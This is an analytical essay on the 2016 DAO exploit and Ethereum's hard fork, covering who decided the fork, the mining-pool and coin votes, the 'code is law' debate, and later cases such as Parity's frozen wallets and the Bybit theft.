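The letter's strongest support was The DAO's published terms, which it quoted. The terms state that "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation", that all other descriptions of the fund are for education only, and that the code takes priority where a description conflicts with it. On this reading, investors had agreed to whatever the code allowed, including the drain. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) likewise concluded that the drain "wasn't really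 a hack at all".

Hacking Distributed had raised a related doubt on the day of the attack. People can't call something a bug without a specification of what the program should do, and The DAO had none apart from the code, which had hardly any comments.

Those who called it theft replied that the investors had consented to a purpose, not to a bug. Bity pointed out that The DAO existed to fund projects, whereas the attacker had taken the ether as a reward for finding an exploit. In his post on contract security, Buterin defined theft from a smart contract as a gap between what people intended and what the code does. He argued that if the two were always the same, every supposed theft would be a donation.

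He admitted that intent is hard to define. He argued, borrowing from friendly AI researchers, that human values are too complex to write out in full, so any attempt leaves some case uncovered. If so, a written specification would have made the dispute easier to settle, but it could also have had gaps.

The attacker had offered to pay miners who refused the fork, which Bity also took as a sign of bad intent. This is weak evidence, since a person with an honest claim to the money might also have paid to defend it.

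The code itself is better evidence, because the split function set a holder's token balance to zero after paying out their share. That step makes sense only if each holder was meant to be paid once. So even someone who accepted the code as the only authority could see that it was not supposed to pay the same claim thirty times, especially with other investors' money.

Legal scholars have since questioned whether code can be the only authority. Cohney and Hoffman (2020), in *Transactional Scripts*, argue that contract law can make sense of bugs in code that carries out transactions. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous*, argues that a program has a definite meaning only because programmers and users agree on what the instructions in its language do, and that they can disagree about that or change it. The DAO is his most famous example.

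Grimmelmann's point also weakens the letter's case against the fork. If anything the running software permits is legitimate, then the transfer on 20 July was legitimate too, because most of the network had chosen to run software that permitted it. To call the fork a seizure, the letter's writer had to appeal to something outside the code, such as a right to keep one's property, and the investors could make the same appeal about the ether they had lost.

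## Who had to agree to the fork, and how was agreement reached?

Ethereum had no procedure for approving a hard fork, and nobody had the authority to order one. Anyone could write or run software that moved The DAO's ether into a refund contract. But if only ten people had run it, they would have been alone on their own chain, with refunds in coins that nobody else wanted. The fork would help The DAO's investors only if most of the people who gave ether its value switched to the same new software at the same block.

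The fork required agreement from the developers who wrote the software, the miners who added blocks, the exchanges where people traded ether, and the ordinary users who ran Ethereum on their own computers. *The DAO* (Santos, 2018), a master's thesis on how people govern Ethereum, has a similar list but puts the Ethereum Foundation in place of ordinary users.

### The developers

Quartz's *Everything you need to know about the Ethereum hard fork*, published a few days before the fork, says Ethereum had seven core developers, led by Buterin. They decided what the new version of Ethereum would contain, including which accounts the fork would empty and when, but they could not make anyone install it.

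More than one team had to cooperate, because the Foundation produced Geth and outside developers produced Parity. If only Geth had included the fork, Parity's users would have stayed on the old chain even if they wanted to switch. On the day of the fork, Buterin reported that computers running Geth, Parity and a third version written in Java had all followed the new chain.

Quartz describes a hard fork as a unilateral decision by the developers, after which miners, exchanges and the makers of major apps choose whether to join. Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. Both descriptions are fair, because the developers alone chose what to propose, but the proposal would have had no effect unless others adopted it.

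### The mining pools

A miner working alone might wait a long time between rewards, so most miners joined pools, which combined their computing power and shared the rewards. Each pool's operator ran the Ethereum software and so chose which chain everyone in the pool would work on.

Dwarfpool, the largest pool, had about a quarter of all mining power, according to CoinDesk's *The Hard Fork* (2016). CCN (also known as CryptoCoinsNews) reported that Dwarfpool, Ethpool and Ethermine together had more than 42 percent. Ethpool and Ethermine had the same operator, so two operators controlled that share, and a third with another 8 percent would have given them a majority. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd similarly wrote in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that two or three people could deliver most of Ethereum's mining power.

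The pools asked their members before deciding. The operator of Ethpool and Ethermine announced the voting rules on Ethereum's forum in *DAO hard-fork voting on ethpool & ethermine* (dr_pra, 2016). Votes would count in proportion to mining power, with no minimum turnout. The operator could overrule the result if someone found a security problem or if the pool was going to end up on the losing chain.

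| Pool | Mining power that voted | Result | What the pool did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarfpool | Under 7% | Majority for | Supported the fork |
| Ethermine | 14% | 75% for | Supported the fork |
| Ethpool | 23% | 65% against | Supported the fork |

CoinDesk reported these turnouts two days before the fork. If they changed little after that, the votes in all three pools came from at most about 6 percent of Ethereum's mining power.

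A day before CoinDesk's report, CCN reported that more than 81 percent of voters on both Ethpool and Ethermine favoured the fork. The Ethpool vote then turned against it. One miner wrote on the forum that a customer had rented his machines for about 50 percent more than ordinary mining paid, and other users suspected that someone was buying votes against the fork. Ethpool's operator supported the fork anyway. The other large pools were going to support it, and Ethpool's miners would have lost income on a chain that everyone else had left.

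F2Pool, which also ran a large Bitcoin pool, told CoinDesk that it opposed rushed or controversial hard forks on principle and would not adopt this one "unless we have to", but indicated that it would probably go along with it.

### The exchanges

Exchanges decided which chain's coins people could sell as ether. Poloniex and Kraken handled more than half of all ether trading, according to CoinDesk, and both planned to suspend deposits and withdrawals around the fork. Kraken said its customers' ether balances would afterwards be held in the coins of whichever chain had the most miners, and Bitfinex announced much the same policy.

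So the exchanges were waiting for the miners, while the miners wanted to earn coins that the exchanges would trade. Kiffer, Levin and Mislove (2017) compared the two chains in *Stick a fork in it* and found that a given amount of mining earned almost the same number of dollars on either one, as one would expect if miners moved to whichever chain paid better. In July 2016 nearly everyone had a reason to join the side they thought would win, so an early sign of support could matter far more than the number of people behind it.

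### The coin vote

The Foundation looked for such a sign in carbonvote, an online poll of ether holders. A voter sent a transaction containing no ether to one of two addresses, for or against the fork, and the vote counted in proportion to the ether in the voter's account. The coins never have to leave the voter's wallet, as *Ethereum Classic Carbon Voting Experiments*, a later project that borrowed the method, notes, so voting was cheap and safe.

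According to OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles, accounts holding 3.96 million ether voted for the fork and accounts holding 0.57 million voted against, which is 87 percent in favour. Turnout was low, at a little over 5 percent of all ether. This estimate relies on DuPont's figure that The DAO's 12 million ether made up about 14 percent of the supply, which implies a total of roughly 86 million.

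The totals also don't show how many people took part. Votes were weighted by ether, so a few rich accounts could have settled the result. A vote by headcount would have needed a way to check that each voter was a different person. *Carbonvote 2.0*, a successor to the original tool, offers both ether-weighted and headcount polls, and uses a credential system for the headcount polls.

The disputed ether was probably not counted in the vote, because it was in The DAO's contracts rather than in personal accounts. The attacker could not vote with the stolen ether, and investors in The DAO could vote only with other ether they owned. But many of those who voted in favour may have held DAO tokens and expected a refund.

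The poll establishes only that supporters far outweighed opponents among the ether that voted. The 95 percent that didn't vote shouldn't be counted as opposed, since opponents could vote as easily as supporters. Many owners probably didn't know about the poll or didn't care, and others kept their coins at an exchange and could not vote themselves.

### The default setting

The poll had a large effect despite its small turnout because Wilcke had promised that it would set Geth's default option. Anyone who installed the new version without choosing a side would get the winning option.

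For the soft fork in June, miners who supported the freeze had to start Geth with an extra instruction, while opponents could run the program normally, according to Szilágyi's announcement for the Ethereum Foundation (2016). In July, only opponents had to add an instruction.

| What a miner using Geth did | Soft fork, June | Hard fork, July |
|---|---|---|
| Updated and changed nothing | Opposed the freeze | Joined the fork |
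| Updated and added the instruction | Supported the freeze | Stayed on the old chain |
| Did not update | Followed the majority | Stayed on the old chain |

This gave the developers influence over people who were not paying attention. Todd thought that official releases in a controversy were "highly persuasive at best, coercive at worst". He wanted the protocol itself to count votes, one per coin, and carry out the result. He argued that a poll that only informed the developers would not be enough, because someone could rig it, and if the result was unclear people would turn to Buterin for an answer.

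Geth's arrangement was a compromise between an opinion poll and the binding vote that Todd wanted. The result set Geth's default, which anyone running the software could change. Todd accepted that a coin vote excluded people who had invested time in Ethereum instead of money, and that somebody would still have to design it. It would also have needed new protocol code, with only weeks left before the attacker could move the ether.

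The default probably wasn't decisive, though. In June it had worked against intervention, and the pools intervened anyway. Miners with about 57,400 megahashes of mining power voted for the freeze and miners with 17,200 voted against it, according to figures a miner posted in *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine* (2016). That was 77 percent in favour, with about a quarter of Ethpool's roughly 305,900 megahashes represented in the vote. Ethermine had already switched the soft fork on, and Ethpool was due to follow the same day. Pool operators read the instructions and chose deliberately, so the default mattered mostly to people who ran their own software.

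### How many followed

Buterin reported that roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain on the day of the fork. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (Baronchelli, 2021) reports that about 15 percent of those involved in the decision continued with the old chain.

Kiffer and colleagues examined the blocks on both chains and concluded that the old chain lost about 90 percent of its computers at once. They inferred this from how slowly new blocks appeared, so their figure reflects mining power rather than the number of computers. Ethereum adjusts mining difficulty to produce a block about every 14 seconds, but only gradually, so the few miners left on the old chain faced a difficulty set for the whole network. For most of a day they produced almost no blocks, and at the worst point the average gap between blocks was more than 1,200 seconds.

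A gap that long, some 86 times the target, suggests that the old chain briefly had only about 1 percent of the pre-fork mining power. If so, most of the miners outside Buterin's 85 percent were not mining the old chain either. Perhaps they had paused to see what would happen.

The old chain took two days to return to its normal speed. Over the next two weeks, mining became harder there and easier on the new chain by similar amounts, which Kiffer and colleagues take to mean that some miners returned to the old chain. Over the following months, the new chain had roughly ten times as much mining power as the old one.

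These figures leave out the users who ran Ethereum without mining, who had the least influence of the four groups. Their computers could reject a block but not add one, so if they rejected the fork, they could only use whatever chain the remaining miners kept going.

### Conflicts of interest

Buterin was one of the DAO's twelve curators, which is hard to reconcile with Quartz's statement that the core developers "didn't really have anything to do with the DAO". DuPont writes that the online community around the fund appointed the curators in April, and that their names gave it the backing of prominent people in the industry. Slock.it, which had written the faulty code, also wrote a specification for the fork.

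Some of the developers may also have had money in the fund. Todd wrote that many of them, perhaps most, had significant financial interests at stake, and Kiffer and colleagues say that many Ethereum developers stood to lose a significant investment. Neither source names the developers or gives amounts, so it is unclear whether the people who wrote the fork stood to recover their own money, or how much.

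Todd also objected to the pressure on opponents. On the day of the attack, Slock.it used its Twitter account to ask for the identity of anyone coordinating opposition to a hard fork, and included Stephan Tual's email address. Todd took this as a veiled threat. Slock.it may have been looking for the attacker, who had an obvious interest in organising such opposition, but its request covered critics as well.

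A developer with DAO tokens would have received the same rate as any other holder, and Buterin's role as a curator was public. Critics had interests too. Todd, for example, worked on a rival currency. The developers' interests don't make the fork wrong, but they weaken the claim that neutral technicians were carrying out the community's wishes, because the same people chose the poll, its deadline and what effect its result would have.

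### "Code is law"

The main objection to the fork was that nobody should reverse the drain, because Ethereum's purpose was to run agreements that nobody could reverse. People summed up this view as "code is law". Someone could hold it and still believe that the drain was theft.

Ethereum's documentation had promised applications "without any possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or third-party interference". Quartz gives the example of a contract that pays activists under an oppressive government. The government cannot stop it by sending an order to an office or seizing a server, because the contract runs on computers all over the world. But if the people running most of those computers can agree to take money from a thief, they can also agree to take it from the activists. So people the majority dislikes, who need the promise most, could no longer rely on it.

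Todd added that such power attracts people who want to use it. He asked what Buterin would say to an FBI agent who wanted help with the hack of an exchange, or to a Russian official who wanted to freeze an American exchange's money on a pretext, in retaliation for sanctions. Once developers have moved funds through a fork, they can no longer tell officials that it is impossible. They can only refuse, and officials can punish them for refusing.

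Other critics worried about fairness. Vinay Gupta, a strategist at the Ethereum company ConsenSys, told Quartz that the fork might be a one-off or might lead to endless complaints from people wanting back the 25 cents they had lost. Quartz compared the position to that of central banks when they had to bail out failing banks in 2008, and Gupta agreed that Ethereum's community had "a lot in common with central banks". On the forum, miners asked why Ethereum should bail out gamblers.

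Supporters replied that Ethereum's users had always been able to change its rules. The network was a year old and had several hard forks planned. One miner in the thread dr_pra opened advised anyone who wanted fixed rules to use Bitcoin. On this view, the network's own users had chosen the fork, so it was not third-party interference. That answers part of the objection, but unlike an ordinary upgrade, which changes the rules for everyone, the fork took the balances of particular accounts, some of whose owners might never have agreed.

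A better reply was that doing nothing was also a decision, because once people know they can return stolen money with little harm to anyone else, leaving it with the thief favours the thief. The miners attributed a version of this argument to Gavin Andresen, a leading Bitcoin developer. They added that code exists to serve people, so if a program permits a massive theft, that is a reason to change it.

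Supporters also doubted that the fork would set much of a precedent. One miner contrasted the DAO with Mt. Gox, a collapsed bitcoin exchange whose missing coins had spread too widely by the time anyone discovered the loss. The DAO's ether was still locked in place, which would rarely be true for later victims. If that is right, Gupta's endless complaints would mostly fail for practical reasons.

Opinion later moved against intervention as well. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports on a Twitter poll that Buterin ran about three years after the fork. He asked how much ether would have to be at stake in a hack for people to support a similar rescue, and 63 percent of almost 14,600 respondents said that no amount would justify it. The respondents were self-selected, and the question described cancelling all activity since the hack, which is more drastic than what happened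 in 2016. Still, the result does not fit well with the fear that one rescue would create a constant demand for more. Todd's worry is harder to dismiss, because everybody now knows that a rescue is possible, however reluctant people become to support one.

### The chain that kept the theft

Those who rejected the fork stayed on the old chain. Ethereum Classic's *Declaration of Independence* promised to continue a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference", in almost the same words as Ethereum's original documentation.

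Kiffer and colleagues note that few people expected the old chain to last, so nobody had prepared for two sets of coins. But Ethereum Classic, as the old chain became known, had owners from the start. Everyone who held ether before the fork also had coins on the old chain, and could sell them as soon as an exchange accepted them. By August, when the Robin Hood volunteers tried to sell theirs, Poloniex and Kraken were both handling the old chain's coins, even though most miners had plainly chosen the new one.

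Once the coins had a price, miners could make money by mining them. The almost equal earnings on the two chains suggest that many miners chose whichever chain paid more, though some miners and buyers surely believed in "code is law".

People used the old chain, Ethereum Classic, as well as trading its coins. For most of the nine months after the fork, Ethereum had only about two and a half times as many transactions as Ethereum Classic, despite its much larger lead in mining. But some of these transactions were payments copied from one chain to the other, mostly from Ethereum to Ethereum Classic.

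The old chain gained mining power when Ethereum switched from miners to validators in September 2022. Forkast's *ETC mining hashrate reaches ATH after Merge* reports that the old chain's mining power reached a record about eleven hours after the switch, 371 percent above the previous day's level.

The fork could succeed without everyone's consent, as long as enough miners, exchanges and users backed it for the name "Ethereum" and most of the value to follow. In return, its supporters had to accept a second chain on which the theft was not reversed. If the two sides had been closer in size, the refunds would have been worth much less, and people with no stake in The DAO would have had to guess which ether would keep its value.

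### Did a small group decide?

Scholars of the episode tend to emphasise the role of a small circle. DuPont argues that once the attack began, people fell back on their existing ties to negotiate with and influence one another, instead of governing by code as planned. Santos gives the Foundation a steering role and warns that groups without a formal structure tend to develop an informal hierarchy. Fortune reported that Ethereum's developers lobbied for the fork.

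Jentzsch, The DAO's lead developer, praised developers, miners, exchanges and researchers for reaching consensus under time pressure, often by setting aside their personal opinions, in a blog post quoted in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. He had good reason to be grateful, but he was right that many separate groups had to act. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing what Buterin calls Ethereum's "social layer", the people who together define the network's priorities.

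DuPont and Santos are more convincing about who shaped the decision. A handful of developers wrote the proposal and chose the date, and a few pool operators supplied the mining power. The wider public had little say beyond two kinds of poll, each of which drew votes from only about 5% of the eligible coins or mining power.

But the leaders could not always get what they wanted. Buterin had proposed the soft fork, Geth had included it, and pools had begun to switch it on. Three outside researchers then ended it by publishing a flaw in it. Buterin and his colleagues depended on other experts to find their plans sound, so no one had to outvote him to stop the soft fork.

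The people who followed the developers did not necessarily approve of the fork. Ethpool's operator went against the pool's own vote because the other pools were joining, F2Pool disliked the idea, and the exchanges had promised to accept whichever chain the miners chose. The 85 percent following shows that most miners expected the fork to succeed, but it is much less certain how many of them wanted it.

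The concentration of mining in large pools also saved time. The large pools opened their polls by Friday 15 July, and CCN reported that Ethpool and Ethermine planned to have all their machines upgraded by the following Tuesday, the day before the fork. Thousands of miners working alone would each have had to hear about the change, decide whether to support it and install the software in the same few days.

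## How much did the share of all ether at stake matter?

The DAO held about 14.5 percent of all ether when the attack began, and the attacker took about 4.5 percent of the total supply. Either share was large enough to worry people who had never bought a DAO token. Supporters of the fork argued that much of Ethereum's community had lost money, that the price of ether might collapse, and that the attacker might one day gain power over the network.

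### The two shares

Ethereum launched in 2015 with 72,009,990.5 ether, according to Etherscan's *Ether Total Supply and Market Capitalization Chart*. Miners then earned 5 ether for each block, and by 17 June 2016 they had added a little over 1.7 million blocks. Ethereum also paid smaller rewards for valid blocks that narrowly missed a place in the chain. Over all the years of mining, these came to about 7 percent of the main rewards. If the proportion was similar in the first year, the supply at the time of the attack was:

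**72.0 million + 8.6 million + 0.6 million ≈ 81 million ether**

| | Ether | Share of 81 million |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in the sale | 11.99 million | 14.8% |
| In the main contract before the attack | 11.73 million | 14.5% |
| Taken by the attacker | 3.64 million | 4.5% |
| Left in the main contract | 8.09 million | 10.0% |

DuPont's 14 percent is slightly low for 12 million ether, since it implies a supply of 86 million, which is more than existed. In May, when The DAO had raised 11.5 million ether, Hacking Distributed gave its share as 16 percent. That is its share of the 72 million ether that existed at Ethereum's launch, so the figure probably leaves out everything miners had earned since then.

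The amount at risk also changed. On 17 June, the whole 14.5 percent of ether was at risk from anyone who could copy the attack. Four days later, the Robin Hood volunteers had moved most of the remaining 10 percent, but into child DAOs with the same bug. Without a fork, investors would certainly have had trouble recovering the 4.5 percent the attacker had taken, and might have lost some of the rest in a DAO war.

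### Were ether holders themselves the victims?

In *Consequences of an Ethereum Fork*, a July 2016 essay in Finyear, Matt Chwierut of the research firm Smith + Crown wrote that Ethereum's core community had probably invested heavily in The DAO and might not be able to afford to lose $150 million. He added that the loss might put consumers off Ethereum, especially if many enthusiasts lost money, and that this could discourage the development of consumer services.

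However, a large share of the ether can belong to a small share of the people. In mid-May, the hundred largest holders had just over 46 percent of the DAO tokens sold so far, which meant that much of the refund would go to a few big investors. Some investors also had influence over the decision to fork. Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum's hard fork will cause problems coming year* reports that several people at the Ethereum Foundation owned DAO tokens.

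Chwierut asked what would have happened if a Chinese team with mostly Chinese investors and no ties to the Foundation had lost a fund of the same size. The share of all ether at stake would have been the same. If people would have refused a fork in that case, the victims' connections mattered more than the share.

The effect of the share can't be tested directly, but Bitcoin provides a rough comparison. Investment analyst Tuur Demeester said in Bitcoin Magazine's *Ethereum's DAO Forking Crisis* that the Mt. Gox theft took 7 percent of all bitcoin and that nobody suggested a fork to return it. Chwierut values that theft at $460 million, about eight times the loss from The DAO. The missing bitcoin had already spread widely, and many Bitcoin users opposed such interventions on principle. A large share was therefore not enough to produce a rescue without the other conditions.

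Vlad Zamfir, an Ethereum researcher who had signed the May call for a moratorium, argued for a fork to limit the harm to people who had never chosen to take the risk. He made this argument in *The DAO Hard Fork, and the Negotiation that Couldn't Happen*, a post that the user cooper10510 copied to another site. His example was the legal and regulatory precedents that the theft might set. This reason to intervene did not depend on who the investors were. It is also a better argument that size mattered, because a larger theft is more likely to attract regulators and hurt bystanders.

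### Would the theft have ruined the price?

On the day of the attack, Dino Mark, who co-wrote the call for a moratorium, told a group of exchange operators that ether would not recover if the attacker sold millions of coins. "The price will be $0.50," he wrote, according to *'Will ETH Survive?'*, an excerpt from Shin's book (2022). Tristan D'Agosta of Poloniex replied that traders were much more likely to panic if they thought the blockchain was unreliable.

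Three days later, a contributor agreed with D'Agosta in a CoinDesk opinion piece (2016). The contributor argued that ether had value only because people trusted smart contracts, so reversing one would do more damage than the theft. Bitcoin had recovered after falling 94 percent, from $31 to $2, and the contributor thought ether could do the same.

Ether's price fell about 24 percent on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE, and The Block reports a fall from $20 to $13. With 81 million ether in existence, a $7 drop cut their total value by about $570 million, roughly ten times what the stolen ether was worth. Most of this paper loss was on ether held outside The DAO, so people who had never invested in the fund had good reason to care about the outcome.

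But the fall in price does not show that a fork would help. The attacker had sold nothing and could not withdraw any ether for weeks, so traders were reacting to what they expected. Some may have feared that the attacker would sell, and others that there would be a fork, and the price does not show how much each fear contributed.

Ethereum Classic provides a test of Mark's forecast, because the attacker kept the coins there. In September 2016, CoinDesk valued those 3.64 million coins at more than $5 million, or at least $1.37 each. The price was well above $0.50 even though most miners and developers had left that chain. The test is imperfect because the attacker had not yet sold any coins, but it makes a collapse to $0.50 on the main chain look unlikely.

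### Could the attacker have gained power over Ethereum?

In 2016, control over which blocks joined the chain depended on mining power, not on owning ether. But Ethereum's developers planned to replace mining with proof of stake. *Proof of Stake FAQs* explains that validators in such a system vote on new blocks, with each vote weighted by the validator's deposit. A thief who deposited enough ether could therefore gain a large share of the vote.

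The attacker's weight would have depended on how much ether everyone else deposited. If the attacker had deposited everything, the calculation would be:

**attacker's share of votes = attacker's deposit ÷ all deposits**

| Share of all ether deposited, including the attacker's | Votes with 4.5% of all ether | Votes with 14.5% of all ether |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 24% |
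| 30% | 15% | 48% |
| 15% | 30% | 97% |

In the system Ethereum eventually adopted, validators with two-thirds of the deposits must agree before a block becomes final, so an attacker with a third of the deposits can stop blocks from becoming final. With 4.5 percent of all ether, the attacker would have reached a third only if total deposits were below about 13.5 percent of the supply. With The DAO's full 14.5 percent, the attacker could have reached a third even if more than 40 percent of all ether was on deposit. The worry was serious on the first day, but much weaker once the volunteers had secured most of The DAO's remaining ether.

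According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, even an attacker with a powerful validator cannot create ether or drain other people's accounts, because the rest of the network checks every transaction. The main danger is that the attacker could delay or disrupt the chain.

Manfred Karrer, the developer of the Bitsquare exchange, rejected the argument. He told Bitcoin Magazine that if one hostile holder could endanger proof of stake, the planned system was insecure and the developers should delay it. Anyone rich enough could buy the same amount of ether, so returning the stolen coins would remove one possible attacker without fixing the weakness. Karrer was right about the design, though a thief, who paid nothing for the coins, has less to lose than a buyer by damaging their value.

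The switch also came much later than many people expected, in September 2022. By then miners had enlarged the supply by about half, and 3.64 million ether would have been only about 3 percent of it. Today a single company, BitMine, holds more than the attacker did by either measure. According to *Ether Kurs* (2026), a market report on the German site aktiencheck.de, BitMine held 6,093,204 ether at the end of November 2026, or 4.98 percent of the supply, and had 5,227,037 of it on deposit. BitMine is a listed company that loses money when the price of ether falls, so it is far less threatening than an anonymous thief. Still, holding close to 5 percent of the supply has not given BitMine control of Ethereum.

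The fear of a price collapse and the fear of a hostile validator also partly exclude each other, because an attacker could not have sold ether and kept the votes that came with it.

### "Too big to fail"

Within hours of the attack, critics were calling a fork a bailout of a fund that had become too big to fail, like the banks that governments rescued in 2008 because their collapse would have hurt everyone else. In CoinDesk's *Will Ethereum Fork?*, which covered the debate that day, Marc Warne, who ran a cryptocurrency brokerage, said a fork would return everyone's ether "with no collateral damage at all".

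The objection is that a rescue affects what people do afterward. Suppose two funds have the same bug, one with 12 million ether and the other with 12,000, and the network rescues only the larger. Investors then have a reason to prefer the largest fund even if its code is worse, and their money makes it larger still. Chwierut added that founders would have a reason to recruit Ethereum's developers to their boards, since connections might also help them get a fork.

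The DAO had grown far larger than planned. Marek Palatinus, who ran a large Bitcoin mining pool, told Bitcoin Magazine that its target had been $500,000 and that letting it exceed that amount was an expensive mistake. The DAO's investors had also received a public warning in May, and the fork refunded those who ignored it.

*An Ethereum hard fork is not a bailout*, a blog post from Colony, which makes tools for online organisations, replied that taxpayers had paid for the bank rescues while the bankers went largely unpunished. The fork would take the money back from a thief, which the post compared to stopping a bank robbery. This is a good objection to the word "bailout", since nobody outside The DAO had to pay for the refunds. It doesn't address the worry about incentives, because investors who expect a refund have less reason to check the code, no matter who pays.

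A better reply is that some threshold is unavoidable. A hard fork takes the same effort and carries the same risk of a split whether it returns 12,000 ether or 12 million. Accepting that effort and risk makes little sense for a small loss, just as few people would go to court over a stolen pen. Victims of small losses still lose out, but because of the effort and risk involved in helping them, not favouritism towards the large fund.

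Chwierut wanted Ethereum to write down its conditions for future forks, so rescues wouldn't depend on the mood of influential people. Colony admitted in its post that no objective test existed and suggested that people would know a deserving case when they saw one. The drawback of a published threshold is that investors would know how large a fund must be to count as safe, but leaving it unwritten favours people with good connections.

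Colony's *Why a post hard fork Ethereum will be more valuable* cited the fierce debate over the fork as a reason not to fear that one rescue would lead to many. The later Twitter poll supports this view, since most respondents rejected a similar fork whatever the amount at stake. An investor who relied on a rescue after 2016 would have been taking a large risk.

### The same shares today

BitMine's statement puts the supply at 122.3 million ether. Financial Watch's *Ether Falls to $1,242 for Lowest Price Since January 2023* (2026) gives a price of $1,351.90 early on 6 December 2026. The attacker's 4.5 percent share would now be about 5.5 million ether, worth $7.4 billion, and The DAO's 14.5 percent share would be about 17.7 million ether, worth $24 billion.

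Few holders are close to that size. All the American exchange-traded funds that hold ether had a combined 4.19 percent of its market value in early December, according to another *Ether Kurs* report. A thief would have to empty all of them to come close to the attacker's share, and even with BitMine's holdings added, the total would be well below The DAO's share.

These conversions hold the share constant, but a comparison could just as well hold constant the number of coins or their dollar value, and the results are very different:

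| What stays the same as in the 2016 theft | Ether | Share of supply | Value in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ether | 5.5 million | 4.5% | $7.4 billion |
| Number of coins | 3.64 million | 3.0% | $4.9 billion |
| Dollar value, taken as $60 million | 44,000 | 0.04% | $60 million |

The link between the two measures is simple:

**dollar value = share of supply × market value of all ether**

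Just before the attack, all ether was worth about $1.6 billion, so 1 percent of it was worth $16 million. In December 2026, 1 percent was worth about $1.65 billion. crypto.news' *Roughly 23% of Ether (ETH) Supply Locked in Smart Contracts* (2021) reports a similar comparison by Anthony Sassano, who co-founded the information site EthHub. He estimated that contracts held around 23 percent of all ether in both June 2016 and 2021, but that the value of this share had risen from $230 million to $63 billion. If his estimate for 2016 is right, The DAO alone held more than half of the ether in contracts at the time, so one bug could endanger most of it.

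A theft of $600 million today would be ten times as large as the DAO theft in dollars, but it would involve only about 0.36 percent of all ether, roughly a twelfth of the share the DAO attacker took. Most holders other than the victims would therefore have much less at stake in getting the money back.

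## Which conditions do later cases show to be needed?

Later cases suggest that people can recover stolen cryptocurrency even when there is no built-in delay and the theft does not involve a large share of the currency. In 2025, the validators of Gnosis Chain, a small blockchain, froze about $9.4 million and later returned it. In 2026, a twelve-member council twice froze stolen funds on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. On Ethereum, nobody has repeated the 2016 rescue, even for the roughly 514,000 ether stuck in broken wallets since 2017.

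### Parity's frozen wallets

Parity, the company behind one of the two main programs for running Ethereum, also wrote code for multi-signature wallets, which are smart contracts that pay out only when several people approve. Each wallet relied on a separate contract, a shared library, for much of its code. Parity had left the library without an owner. In November 2017 a user took ownership of it and then destroyed it, and the wallets that depended on it could no longer pay anyone.

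CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* puts the trapped funds at 513,774.16 ether, roughly 0.5 percent of the supply at the time. In practical terms, this was an easier case than The DAO. Nobody could move the ether, so a rescue had no deadline. The ledger showed which wallets had stopped working, and there was no thief with a rival claim to the funds.

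The first recovery proposals would have changed Ethereum's general rules to let people recover money from many kinds of broken contract. Hacking Distributed (2017) objected that this would end the guarantee that code published at an address can disappear but nobody can replace it. Other contracts relied on this guarantee. If a programmer checked a contract's code and then wrote a second contract that trusted the first with money, the check would be worthless if someone could later put different code at the first contract's address. Ethereum's developers had already postponed another upgrade because of this guarantee, and the developer Nick Johnson had published an argument against breaking it.

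The next attempt was much narrower. *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (5chdn, 2018), known as EIP-999, proposed on 15 April 2018 to put back the one destroyed library, corrected so that nobody could claim or destroy it again. The wallets would then work normally and their owners could withdraw the ether. EIP-999 would not have taken ether from any account, so it was a gentler change than the DAO fork. An editor added it to Ethereum's official list a day later, but that only published it for discussion.

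Johnson supported this version. He told CoinDesk that he favoured helping people when the cost was low compared with the sum involved, it was clear who owned the funds, and the funds were definitely locked up. He thought Parity's case met all three conditions. Programming was not an obstacle either, because the change was simple and a version for Parity's own software already existed.

The opposition was mostly about who would decide. In *EIP-999*, a discussion on the forum Ethereum Magicians, one participant argued that case-by-case rescues let somebody pick winners and losers, which eventually leads to bribery, and asked how much Parity could rationally afford to spend on bribes or on manipulating social media. Another said the real harm was social, because many people had come to blockchains out of distrust for banks and governments, and at a time of great inequality even raising the idea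 would look bad to them.

Johnson's criteria partly answer the complaint about winners and losers, since a published rule leaves less to discretion. But the first criterion favours large losses. Someone who sends 2 ether to an address that nobody controls may have just as clear a claim, and their ether is just as stuck, but a fork would cost far more than it returned. Critics of the DAO fork had made the same complaint about size.

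Brave New Coin reports that Parity then said it had "no intention to split the Ethereum chain". Parity could have released the change in its own software and waited to see who followed, as the developers did in 2016. Once it had ruled out a split, any sizeable group that refused to upgrade could block the rescue. In 2025, the cryptocurrency newsletter 0xResearch described the money as locked forever.

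The newsletter also notes that Parity's Gavin Wood was one of Ethereum's co-founders. Chwierut had suspected that The DAO's investors got their money back partly because of their connections. The Parity case shows that connections are not enough, although they may have helped in 2016.

The lack of a deadline may even have hurt the Parity proposal. In 2016, doing nothing would have let a thief take the ether on a known date. With Parity, doing nothing enriched no thief, left a later rescue possible, and made everyone else's ether slightly scarcer. But other differences between the cases could explain the refusal just as well. Parity's share of all ether was far smaller than The DAO's, the loss looked more like an accident than a theft, and by 2018 Ethereum's users had already been through one split.

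### Bybit's stolen ether

In February 2025, thieves took more than 401,000 ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. DL News valued the loss at about $1.5 billion, much more in dollars than the DAO theft. The stolen ether was only about 0.3 percent of all ether. The thieves dispersed it within days.

The Bybit theft revived talk of a rollback, though Blockworks said no serious person in the Ethereum community wanted one. Its main argument was that a rollback would also have cancelled the transactions of people unconnected to Bybit.

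That objection does not apply to a state change like the one in 2016, but 0xResearch, the newsletter that first published the Blockworks article, rejected every kind of intervention as technically infeasible and a violation of Ethereum's neutrality. It cited three precedents in which Ethereum's users had not intervened: Parity, the theft of $620 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022, and the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars from Multichain in 2023.

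The claim about feasibility is right for the period after the ether dispersed. In the first hours, developers could have written a state change much like the one in 2016. But they would very likely not have won agreement in time, since agreement on the DAO fork took about 29 days.

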